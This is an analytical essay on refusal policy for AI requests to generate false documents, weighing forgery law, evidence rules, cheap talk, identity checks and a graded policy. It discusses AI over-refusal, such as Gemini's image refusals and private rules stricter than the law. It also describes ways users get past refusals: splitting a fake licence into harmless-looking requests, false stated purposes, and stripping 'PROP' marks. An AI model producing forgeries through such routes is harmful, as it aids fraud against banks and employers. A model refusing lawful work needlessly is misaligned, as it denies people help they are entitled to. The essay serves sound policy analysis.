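Legislators sometimes decide in advance how much evidence is enough. The New York State Senate's *Criminal possession of a forged instrument in the second degree; presumption* sets out section 170.27 of the state's Penal Law, under which anyone who possesses two or more forged credit or debit cards "is presumed" to know that they are forged and to intend to defraud, deceive or injure somebody. A jury can normally reject such a presumption, but prosecutors don't need separate evidence of a plan. Jones contrasted this section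 with the law on counterfeit notes, for which the legislature could easily have written a presumption but did not.

An AI company could adopt a similar rule, such as treating a request for a second licence in a different name as a sign of fraud. Whether that is sensible depends on how many honest people would trigger it. Hardly anyone has a good reason to hold two forged payment cards, but a programmer testing accounting software may need fifty different receipts.

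### Admissions and excuses

What people say about themselves is also evidence, and American courts trust some statements more than others. They generally don't let a party prove a fact by repeating what somebody said outside court, but they make an exception for statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person wouldn't have made them without believing them. A New Jersey Courts report on the rules of evidence quotes the federal drafters' explanation that people don't say things that harm themselves unless they have good reason to think them true.

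The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) shows how narrow the exception is. Police stopped Reginald Harris in a rental car with cocaine in the boot. Harris admitted knowing about the drugs but said they belonged to Williamson. The Court held that the exception covered only the parts of this confession that incriminated Harris himself. It reasoned that statements excusing the speaker are the ones people are "most likely to make even when they are false", and that an accompanying admission doesn't make them more believable.

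A user who writes "I know fake licences are illegal, but this one is for a film" makes a small concession and then a claim that helps them. The concession makes them sound frank, but it does nothing to show that there is a film.

The model should usually believe a user who writes "I need my landlord to think I earn more than I do". Anthropic applies the same rule even to security professionals it has vetted. Its *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some refusals for them but prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of access. Exceptions, such as a joke or a line of dialogue for a novel, are often clear from context.

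All this assumes that speakers know which statements will hurt them. Someone who doesn't know that their purpose affects the answer has little reason to lie about it. A teacher who mentions the budgeting class in passing, while asking for help with a whole lesson, is therefore more believable than a user who first mentions a class after the model has refused.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a statement should change a model's view. Let *M* mean that a user is malicious, *H* that the user is honest, and *s* that the user states a benign purpose. Then

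P(*M* | *s*) = P(*s* | *M*) × P(*M*) / [P(*s* | *M*) × P(*M*) + P(*s* | *H*) × P(*H*)]

where P(*M* | *s*) is the probability that a user who makes the statement is malicious.

Suppose again, using invented numbers, that 200 of 10,000 requests for some document are malicious, and that 60% of honest users and 30% of malicious users state a benign purpose. That gives 5,880 statements from honest users and 60 from malicious ones. The malicious share among users who state a benign purpose is therefore 60 out of 5,940, or about 1.0%, half the 2% share among all requests.

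If malicious users notice that the statement works and 90% of them start making it, 180 of the 6,060 statements will be dishonest. That raises the share to about 3.0%, so the statement now counts against the person who makes it. Honest users may then learn that they have to explain themselves, and if 90% of them also make the statement, it no longer counts for or against anyone.

| Who states a benign purpose | Malicious share among those who state one | Malicious share among those who don't |
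|---|---|---|
| 60% of honest users, 30% of malicious users | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 60% of honest users, 90% of malicious users | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 90% of honest users, 90% of malicious users | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The last column matters for request D, whose sender gives no reason. Giving no reason is mildly suspicious at first, but it becomes reassuring once everyone with something to hide has prepared a false one.

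These are small changes in a small malicious share, but they can still change the best answer. With the invented figures used earlier, refusing everyone was better only when that share was above about 1.6%, which lies between 1.0% and 3.0%. A company sees how often users overall state a purpose but not how often malicious users do, so it could keep treating a stated purpose as reassuring for some time after it had stopped being so.

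An admission changes the result much more. Suppose 2 of the 200 malicious users say outright that they want to cheat someone, and 1 of the 9,800 honest users writes the same thing as a joke. Two out of three people who say it are then malicious, compared with one in fifty of all users. But very few malicious users will be so careless, so a model that refuses only after an admission will miss nearly all the malicious users.

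### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call messages like "it's for a film" cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as communication that is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when it can be believed, using the example of Sally, who knows how able she is, and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits someone less able.

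If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better, so that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing from asking.

Request A is like the second version of Sally's problem. An honest film crew and a teenager who wants to get into a bar both want the most realistic licence possible, and both will say whatever produces it. In the invented figures above, only 30% of malicious users lie at first. That is too low if they are as calculating as economic theory assumes, but Farrell and Rabin concede that real people seem to lie less than the theory predicts.

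The model can sometimes make a user's stated purpose more believable by giving an answer that is mainly useful if the purpose is true. If saying "it's for a budgeting class" produces a worksheet with receipts from three invented cafés and some questions for pupils, a teacher will be pleased, but few people planning expense fraud will bother to say it. This doesn't work for request A.

A stated purpose can also have uses besides judging honesty. In *Lecture 4* of a game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) describes a seller who has two goods and wants to sell either one. Buyers can't trust the seller about whether the goods are worth having, but they can trust a statement about which is better. That statement raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds, and the buyer gains as well. Similarly, the model can use "for a museum display" in request C to decide what sort of paper and handwriting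 to draw, even if it gives the words no weight as evidence of good faith.

A stated purpose is more credible when lying about it carries a penalty. The penalty has to fall more heavily on liars than on honest people, or it will only discourage everyone. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for organisations, tries to do this by contract. The applicant describes its research and warrants that the description is true. A false statement is a material breach, and the applicant must compensate OpenAI if misuse of its access leads to a third-party claim.

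Suppose a fraudster expects to make $100 from a false receipt, and a liar who signs a similar contract has a one-in-ten chance of losing $2,000. Signing would cost the fraudster $200 on average, more than the receipt would bring in, while an honest user would lose only the time it takes to read the contract. The deterrent depends on finding the person who signed, so someone who applies under a false name has little to fear from a breach of contract.

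### What the conversation and the product reveal

The easiest additional evidence to get is the rest of the conversation. A teacher who wants receipts for a class can usually say how old the pupils are and what they are supposed to learn, and will accept a change that improves the exercise. If the user stops mentioning the class when offered a receipt from an invented restaurant, that is some evidence that there was no class. Checking for consistency requires no new personal information, and it catches careless liars.

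Asking users about their purpose doesn't catch careful liars. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that everything in a chat comes from the user, so an adversary can make it all up. Another model can write a complete lesson plan in seconds to support a false story. A user can also avoid telling any story by asking separately for a card background, a state seal, and a portrait on a plain backdrop. Each request looks ordinary, and the user can combine the images in an image editor. Meanwhile, honest people who write briefly or in a second language may sound evasive.

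The setting provides evidence of a user's purpose beyond what the user says. Many people reach a model through a product built by another business, often called the operator, which can tell the model what the product is for. Someone who asks for fifty receipts inside a tool for testing accounting software is probably testing accounting software. The operator's description deserves more weight than an anonymous user's because the operator has a contract with the AI company and could lose its business.

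But the operator vouches only for its product. If a testing tool produced better receipts than an ordinary chatbot, some people would sign up just to get them. AI companies seem to recognise this problem in cybersecurity. OpenAI forbids businesses with special access under Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, to pass that access on to their customers. Anthropic approves some services in which a firm's own staff operate the model, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Users give up little privacy when the model relies on the setting, but this approach favours people whose employers buy specialised software over someone making a short film at home with a general chatbot.

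### What an account's history reveals

An account's record can show a pattern that no single request contains, such as a hundred requests for driving licences with the same face and different names.

But honest users greatly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 30% of malicious users and only 1% of honest users order licences in ten or more names. This is strong evidence by Wilson's test, since a malicious user is 30 times as likely to do it. Among the same 10,000 people, however, 60 malicious users and 98 honest ones would place such an order, so only 38% of those who do are malicious. That would justify asking for an explanation or more proof, and perhaps refusing, but it is far less than a criminal court would need.

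A new account has no history to check, and a fraudster can open several. To use account history, the company has to keep records of what people asked for. Anthropic generally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Users with honest but sensitive reasons, such as a novelist researching a crime or a lawyer preparing a fraud case, may not want a company to keep a record of their requests for false documents.

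### Proving who you are

A company that wants stronger evidence than the user's own words can check the user's identity or profession. Wybitul proposes a general scheme for requests whose danger depends on who makes them and why. The developer sorts sensitive answers into categories and decides what proof each category requires. When the model produces a sensitive answer, the system checks whether the user has supplied that proof. If not, it refuses or asks for the proof. In Wybitul's biology example, anyone can get basic information, a gene-editing protocol requires an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

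Identity checks can't make honest users worse off if the company applies them only to requests it already refuses, because those users can still accept the refusal instead of proving who they are. The checks become a burden when the company adds them to things that were freely available. Wybitul thinks this burden would often be small, and estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries, and that a basic identity check costs under $2 per person. Nobody had yet tested the proposal.

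*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the system checks permission only when somebody tries to use a dangerous capability. For documents, a filter that recognised a real state's licence in a finished picture could trigger the check, and people making birthday cards would never notice it.

AI companies now run such schemes for cybersecurity. Anthropic's programme has three levels:

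- Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organisations. An individual needs a physical government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access, for people who test security by attacking systems with permission, is open only to organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and have two certified testers. Anthropic's target is two weeks, and reviews currently take longer.
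- Specialized Access, for tests on systems such as power grids, involves a review in collaboration with the US government.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public register. It tells applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, which is sensible because screenshots are easy to fake.

OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels, Blue and Red, and only organisations can apply for Red. Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else on the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's newest general models, so an independent researcher can pass OpenAI's checks and still get the standard refusals there. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

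An identity check establishes who somebody is, and perhaps what they do for a living, but not what they intend to do with an answer. A genuine prop maker can still sell a fake licence to a teenager. The check also covers only the person who applied, and someone else may be using the account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 individual members have had to log in with a physical security device to keep their special access, which makes it harder for a thief to use a stolen account. The check still has some value against a verified user who means harm, because people who have given their real names know that investigators could find them.

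To get permission to make imitation documents, a user would have to prove their identity with a document, and a fraudster might use an imitation to do it. Anthropic requires the physical card, and sometimes a selfie, which makes this harder than if it accepted an uploaded picture.

The privacy problem is that the company has a record linking a real name to every sensitive request. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks, and suggests monitoring tools that protect individual users' privacy. Exclusion may be a bigger problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic route to a specialised biology model, open to laboratories at American universities. Someone in Nairobi with the same skills and motives would need another route, if one exists. Wybitul recommends temporary manual approval for people who can't get the usual certificates.

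None of these programmes would help the film crew in request A. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only its cyber safeguards, so even an approved security tester who asks for a prop licence gets the usual answer. A scheme for props would also need evidence to check. A studio could show its company registration and a production contract, but a student making a first film might have only a student card and a script, which are both easy to fake.

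### Taking a marked copy

A model can learn something about people's purposes by offering everyone a safer version and seeing who takes it. For example, it could offer a licence with "PROP" across the holder's face, or one from an invented state. Game theorists call this screening, where the side that lacks information sets the terms and the other side's choices reveal some of it.

Suppose that 80% of honest users and 20% of malicious ones accept the marked copy. Then about 0.5% of those who accept are malicious, compared with 7.5% of those who decline. The offer separates people better than the stated purpose did, but more than nine in ten of those who decline are honest, including the film crew that has to shoot a close-up. Declining is a reason to ask for more proof, but a weak reason to accuse anyone.

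Malicious users can learn to accept the offer of a marked copy, just as they can learn to say the document is for a film. But they then have to remove the mark, which is harder if it covers details they would need to reconstruct. So they have to do more than make a false statement, even when that statement has completely fooled the model. Marking the copy also requires no identity check or record of the user's past requests.

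## Should a refusal policy copy the law of forgery at all?

A model can gather evidence about what a user intends, but it still needs a rule for acting on that evidence. The company could write its own rule or borrow one from forgery law, in which case the model would help whenever a person could lawfully make the same document and refuse otherwise.

### The case for following the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, meaning systems that do computer work as well as a human expert, should refuse to break the law even for the people they serve. An agent without this restraint, which the paper calls an "AI henchman", obeys the law only when breaking it isn't worthwhile. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, points out that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, under which employees must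 obey the law whatever their employer orders.

A company could instead give its model ethical values that it chooses itself. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is less legitimate, and cite Google's Gemini as an example. In early 2024 its image generator portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Many people concluded that Google's employees were imposing their politics on users who had asked for nothing unlawful. Rules that an elected legislature makes and independent courts interpret are less open to that complaint. People also broadly agree on where to find the law and who settles disputes about its meaning, which isn't true of ethics.

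*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field and makes a similar case. It adds that courts test legal rules in real disputes, so the rules become more detailed over time. In forgery law, for example, English judges and law reformers have worked through birth certificates altered to impress friends, bogus party invitations and a valuation of jewellery that didn't exist, whereas Anthropic's ban on "falsified documents" leaves it unclear whether a film prop counts. If the legislature changes the law, a model that follows it has a new standard without the company having to invent one.

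A refusal policy that followed the law would also allow a lot of harmless copying, because the core offence requires the double intention. A company that mainly fears embarrassing headlines has no similar reason to limit its refusals.

Kolt and colleagues describe one way to apply the idea, which is to have the AI system obey the rules that would apply if it were human. The human counterpart could be an illustrator in Ohio who receives requests A to D by email and sends the finished work to clients in other states. The illustrator can lawfully draw the receipt and the facsimile letter, and type up the reference, unless they intend a fraud or know they are helping with one. But they probably can't draw the driving licence, because section 1028(a)(1) bans it even if there really is a film.

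This test gives a fairly clear answer for the licence in America. For the other three requests, the answer depends on what the illustrator knows about the client, and the model usually has very little information about the user. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI agent in doubt might predict how a court would decide. Such a prediction helps when the law is unclear, but here the agent is missing a fact about the user. The agent also must not assume that a court will never see the evidence, because it would then help the most careful forgers.

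Neither group of scholars says the law should settle everything. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws AI agents should follow and how strictly, and care much more about murder than about jaywalking. They concentrate on high-stakes uses, especially in government, and regard systems that only generate content as less serious, so a request for a receipt is marginal to their argument. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", which leaves a company free to refuse some lawful requests too.

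### What a court has that a model lacks

Refusing a request doesn't punish anyone, so a company doesn't need to copy the criminal standard of proof. A model that had to be sure of fraud before refusing would almost never refuse. But the company can still use the law's account of what makes a false document wrong, and have its model refuse when the risk of that wrong is high enough.

A refusal policy could easily copy some other practices of courts, which apply published rules, give reasons and allow appeals. Researchers who read the policies of 14 popular generative AI tools found that few explain how a user can appeal against a decision, according to the University of Chicago. So a private rule can be both stricter than the law and harder to challenge. A model could reduce the problem by telling the film crew plainly that it won't draw a real state's licence but will draw one from an invented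 state, so that the crew at least knows which rule to challenge.

A user's intent can also change after the document is made. If an honest maker turns dishonest a month later, courts can still punish the use of the document, but the model can't take the file back. A defender of the legal approach can reply that the later crime is the user's own choice. That is a good reply for receipts but a weaker one for a realistic licence, which is just as dangerous in somebody else's hands.

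The number of requests matters as well. An illustrator who believes a false story about a film makes one bad card, but a model that accepts requests based on that story may make cards for everyone who has read it on a forum. Kolt and colleagues warn that conduct can be harmless when people do it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

Scale also multiplies wrongful refusals. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) argues that if an underlying model refuses something, products built on it may refuse it as well, and users may not know why. The paper is about political criticism, but the point applies to documents. A small accounting software firm could find that it can't generate sample receipts and not know whose rule is responsible. The number of requests is therefore a reason to get the policy right, but doesn't by itself favour a strict one.

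O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge's unusual interpretation could change the behaviour of every law-following system at once. The English ruling on the coach driver's tachograph might be an example, since on one reading it turns almost any written lie into a forgery. Prosecutors can ignore that reading, but a model that applied it literally might refuse to help with any job application that seemed exaggerated.

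Legislators also write laws expecting that they won't be enforced perfectly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit during a medical emergency. Justice Brennan's protester, who paints part of a banknote orange on a placard, could present a similar case. Even if the law forbids the placard, the police will probably leave the protester alone. A model that always refused to draw it would be stricter in practice than the legal system it was copying.

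### Whose law?

Suppose a film-maker in London asks a Californian company's AI system to make a Nevada driving licence, and the company's servers are in Ireland. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including those of the user, the developer, the servers and the people the system's actions affect. They also ask who should choose among them.

If the company applies the strictest law it can find, the film-maker is subject to the American ban on producing the licence. The company may also refuse a British user who wants to send a friend a fake party invitation as a joke, because Canada's forgery offence seems broad enough to cover it. If the company applies the user's local law instead, people in strict countries have a reason to hide where they are.

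The core forgery offences do not differ between jurisdictions on the teacher's receipt or the false expense claim. The differences mostly concern identity papers, banknotes and pranks. A company could therefore apply the shared core everywhere and adjust its rules for identity papers by location, although some users will lie about where they are.

### May a company refuse what the law allows?

An AI company, like a print shop, can turn away lawful work. But a customer turned away by one print shop can usually go to another, whereas a few AI companies supply the models behind a great many products. Their private rules therefore have some of the reach of a law, even though no legislature passed them.

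The Future of Free Speech (2025), a free-expression group that examined the policies of eight AI developers, thinks AI developers should replace vague rules with standards borrowed from human rights law, namely "necessity, proportionality, and transparency". To refuse a request for a false document, a company would need to be able to explain what harm the refusal prevents and why a milder step, such as marking the copy, wouldn't be enough. A company could justify refusing to make a perfect copy of a real state's licence this way, but it would struggle to justify refusing the eighteenth-century letter. No law requires companies to meet this test for every refusal, but the test addresses the complaint about private rules better than a promise to follow forgery law would, because it also covers requests that no legislature has considered.

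### Before the harm or after it

Refusals intervene at a different point from most of forgery law. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three moments at which the state can try to control dangerous behaviour. It can prevent the act, for example by fencing off a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, for example by fining a hotel without sprinklers. Or it can wait for the harm and make somebody pay, as it does after most car accidents.

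A court can convict someone of forgery for making a false document before anybody loses anything, whereas a refusal is meant to prevent the document from being made.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether it is better to regulate beforehand or impose liability afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

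Not knowing who will do harm is a reason to wait before intervening. In an example from Shavell's 2003 work, a state that can't tell whether somebody carrying a gun will threaten anyone may do better to punish people who brandish guns than to ban carrying them. Similarly, a model asked for a receipt can't tell the teacher from the cheat, but an employer who receives an expense claim can ask which client was at the lunch.

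People's limited ability to pay is often a reason to act before harm occurs, as an example from Shavell shows. Suppose an act is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds the benefit, so it is better for society to stop the act. If people pay only when harm occurs, someone with assets of 400 expects to lose only 40 and goes ahead. The threat deters only people with at least 500. A fine of 100 for the act itself, if it is certain to be imposed, deters anyone with at least 50. A refusal also stops people who have no money and people nobody would ever trace.

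The clearest difference between false identity papers and false receipts is how easily the person who used them can be traced. An employer knows who submitted a false receipt, and can dismiss that person or recover the money. A landlord who accepted a false reference at least knows who is living in the flat. But a bank that opened an account on the strength of a false licence may have only a name that doesn't belong to anyone. Enforcement after the harm works badly when the offender is so hard to find, so there is more reason to refuse beforehand.

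Shavell remarks that society could prevent bad driving by seating a police officer beside every driver, but that this would be absurdly expensive. An AI company can do something close to this cheaply, because its model reads every request anyway. But the model's mistakes are still a serious problem, mostly for honest users. A false refusal may lose the company an occasional customer, while a news story about fake passports could hurt it much more, so the company has some incentive to refuse more often than would be best for everybody.

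Shavell also observes that regulators tend to stick to things they can judge with confidence and check easily. They require sprinklers in a hotel, for example, but don't usually say how much wood the owner may keep in the basement. It is likewise easier to judge whether a picture shows a realistic Nevada licence than whether the person asking for a reference has the employer's permission.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, since regulators don't know enough about the risk and people who cause harm sometimes escape paying. O'Keefe and colleagues make the same point with driving, where the law requires a licence beforehand and allows lawsuits after an accident. An AI company can agree to make some doubtful receipts on the assumption that employers and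 courts will deal with some of the cheats.

### Which part of the law is the best model?

The core offence of forgery describes the harm well. It explains why a model can help a museum make a facsimile but shouldn't help a person who admits to planning a fraud. But the offence depends on an intention that the model can't see, so it works better as a statement of the policy's purpose than as a test for each request.

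The bans that ignore purpose are much easier to apply, because a filter can recognise a passport in a finished picture. They make sense for documents that have few honest uses and are dangerous no matter who has them. A company that extended the bans to receipts and letters would be applying them where those reasons don't hold.

The offences for forgery equipment fit the AI company's position best, since it supplies something that other people may misuse. These offences distinguish specialised tools from ordinary ones, and a refusal policy could apply the same distinction to finished documents. A flawless licence on a real state's design is a bit like an engraved plate, so the user would need very good evidence of an honest purpose. A receipt from an invented café is more like a pen, so the model would refuse only if there were signs of fraud.

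The comparison needs two adjustments. New York's offence has the same maximum sentence whether a plate prints car titles or something less valuable, but a refusal policy should take into account how much harm the document could do. And a court must acquit the owner of an ordinary tool if intent isn't proved, while a model can refuse on much weaker evidence or offer something safer.

### Four policies, four requests

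A company could choose among at least four policies. It could refuse to produce listed types of document, such as banknotes, passports and driving licences. It could accept whatever purpose the user states. It could allow any copy that follows rules about form, such as requiring a "specimen" mark or an invented issuer. Or it could use a graded policy that weighs the type of document, its form and the evidence of intent together.

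| Request | Refuse by type | Accept the stated purpose | Require a safe form | Graded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: real state's driving licence, "film prop" | Refuses | Draws a realistic licence | Draws it with "PROP" across the face, or from an invented state | Offers the marked or invented card; considers the real design only with strong proof, and where the law allows it |
| B: restaurant receipt, "budgeting class" | Draws it | Draws it, with a real restaurant's name if asked | Draws one from an invented restaurant | Draws one from an invented restaurant; refuses if the details suggest an expense claim |
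| C: eighteenth-century letter, "museum display" | Draws it | Draws it | Draws it with a facsimile mark | Draws it without a mark unless the user mentions a sale or a lawsuit |
| D: job reference on an employer's letterhead, no reason | Writes it | Asks for a reason, then writes it | Writes the text without letterhead or signature | Does the same, but adds the letterhead if the setting shows that the employer agrees |

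For Request A, refusing by type wrongs an honest film crew. It is the hardest of the four policies to abuse, although a determined user can still assemble the card from separate images. Accepting the stated purpose wrongs whoever relies on the card, such as a bank, and anyone can abuse that policy with one sentence. A safe form of the card is enough for most scenes but not for the close-up.

Under the graded policy, the company could help that crew after checking that the production exists, but it might unfairly refuse a student film-maker who can't prove it, or be fooled by forged production papers. In the United States, the check also creates a legal problem. Once an employee has reviewed and approved the request, somebody at the company knows about that particular licence, and section 1028(a)(1) has no exception for films. An American company may therefore be unable to offer the real design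 even to a studio it trusts.

In Request B, a list of documents to refuse wouldn't protect employers from fake receipts if it left receipts out, but including them would mean refusing the teacher's legitimate request. Accepting the stated purpose doesn't protect employers either, since a cheat can type "it's for a class" as easily as "it's a film prop". A receipt from an invented restaurant would suit the teacher, but it wouldn't stop a cheat whose employer doesn't check receipts carefully.

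Under the graded policy, the AI looks for details that a class doesn't need, so it will sometimes misjudge a teacher who wanted the exercise to feel real. A cheat can get around the policy by asking for a generic receipt and changing the date afterwards.

In Request C, the main danger is refusing or spoiling something harmless. A word printed across the letter would ruin the display, so a form rule should accept a note on the back instead. If a model is too permissive, the victim is probably a collector who buys the letter as an original, or the losing side in a dispute over an old property. Someone planning either fraud could claim to work for a museum, but they would still have to find the right paper and ink and get the letter past professional examiners.

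A list of document types does not help with Request D. If the applicant is lying, the victims include the employer named on the letterhead, the person who relies on the reference, and perhaps an honest applicant who didn't get the job. A policy of accepting stated purposes doesn't help either, because the request gives no purpose, and if the model asks for one, a dishonest applicant will say they are the manager.

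Leaving off the letterhead barely slows the applicant down, because they can paste it in as easily as the manager can. But the model at least hasn't supplied the part of the document that misrepresents who wrote it. Omitting the letterhead also suits a common honest case, in which a busy manager tells an employee to draft their own reference. If the request comes through the employer's company account, the model can add the letterhead under the graded policy, although a dishonest employee may have access to that account too.

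### If the mark comes off

A form rule protects people only while the copy keeps its safe form. A user who gets a licence with "PROP" across it can upload the picture to another image generator and ask it to remove the word. The first company can train its own model to refuse such edits, but it can't control other companies' models, so the mark's effectiveness depends partly on the least restrictive editing tool the user can find.

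In the invented figures used earlier, marking every copy did 4,140 units of harm, less than half as much as refusing everyone, but only if the mark stayed on. If 105 of the 200 malicious users remove it and do the full 60 units of harm each, marking becomes slightly worse than refusing everyone. If all 200 do, the total rises to 14,940 units, which is worse than handing out unmarked copies because honest users still have to put up with the mark.

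Putting an invented issuer on a licence, instead of adding a mark, leaves the user nothing to erase. The user can change the name at the top to "Nevada", but the layout will still be wrong. Someone who knows what a Nevada licence looks like may notice, though a doorman in another state may not.

So a form rule is reasonable when most dishonest users are opportunists, as they may well be with receipts. It works less well for identity papers, because a single successful fake can be worth thousands of dollars, which gives a fraudster good reason to spend an hour removing a mark. The graded policy has the same weakness whenever it offers a marked licence as the safe option. For licences, an invented design is probably the better default, with the mark as an extra precaution.

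The graded policy also depends more than the others on the model's judgement, which can change when a user rewords an ambiguous request. A company can reduce this problem by setting and publishing a fixed answer for identity papers, so that rewording a request doesn't change the result. It can then let the model judge requests for receipts, where a mistake usually does much less harm.
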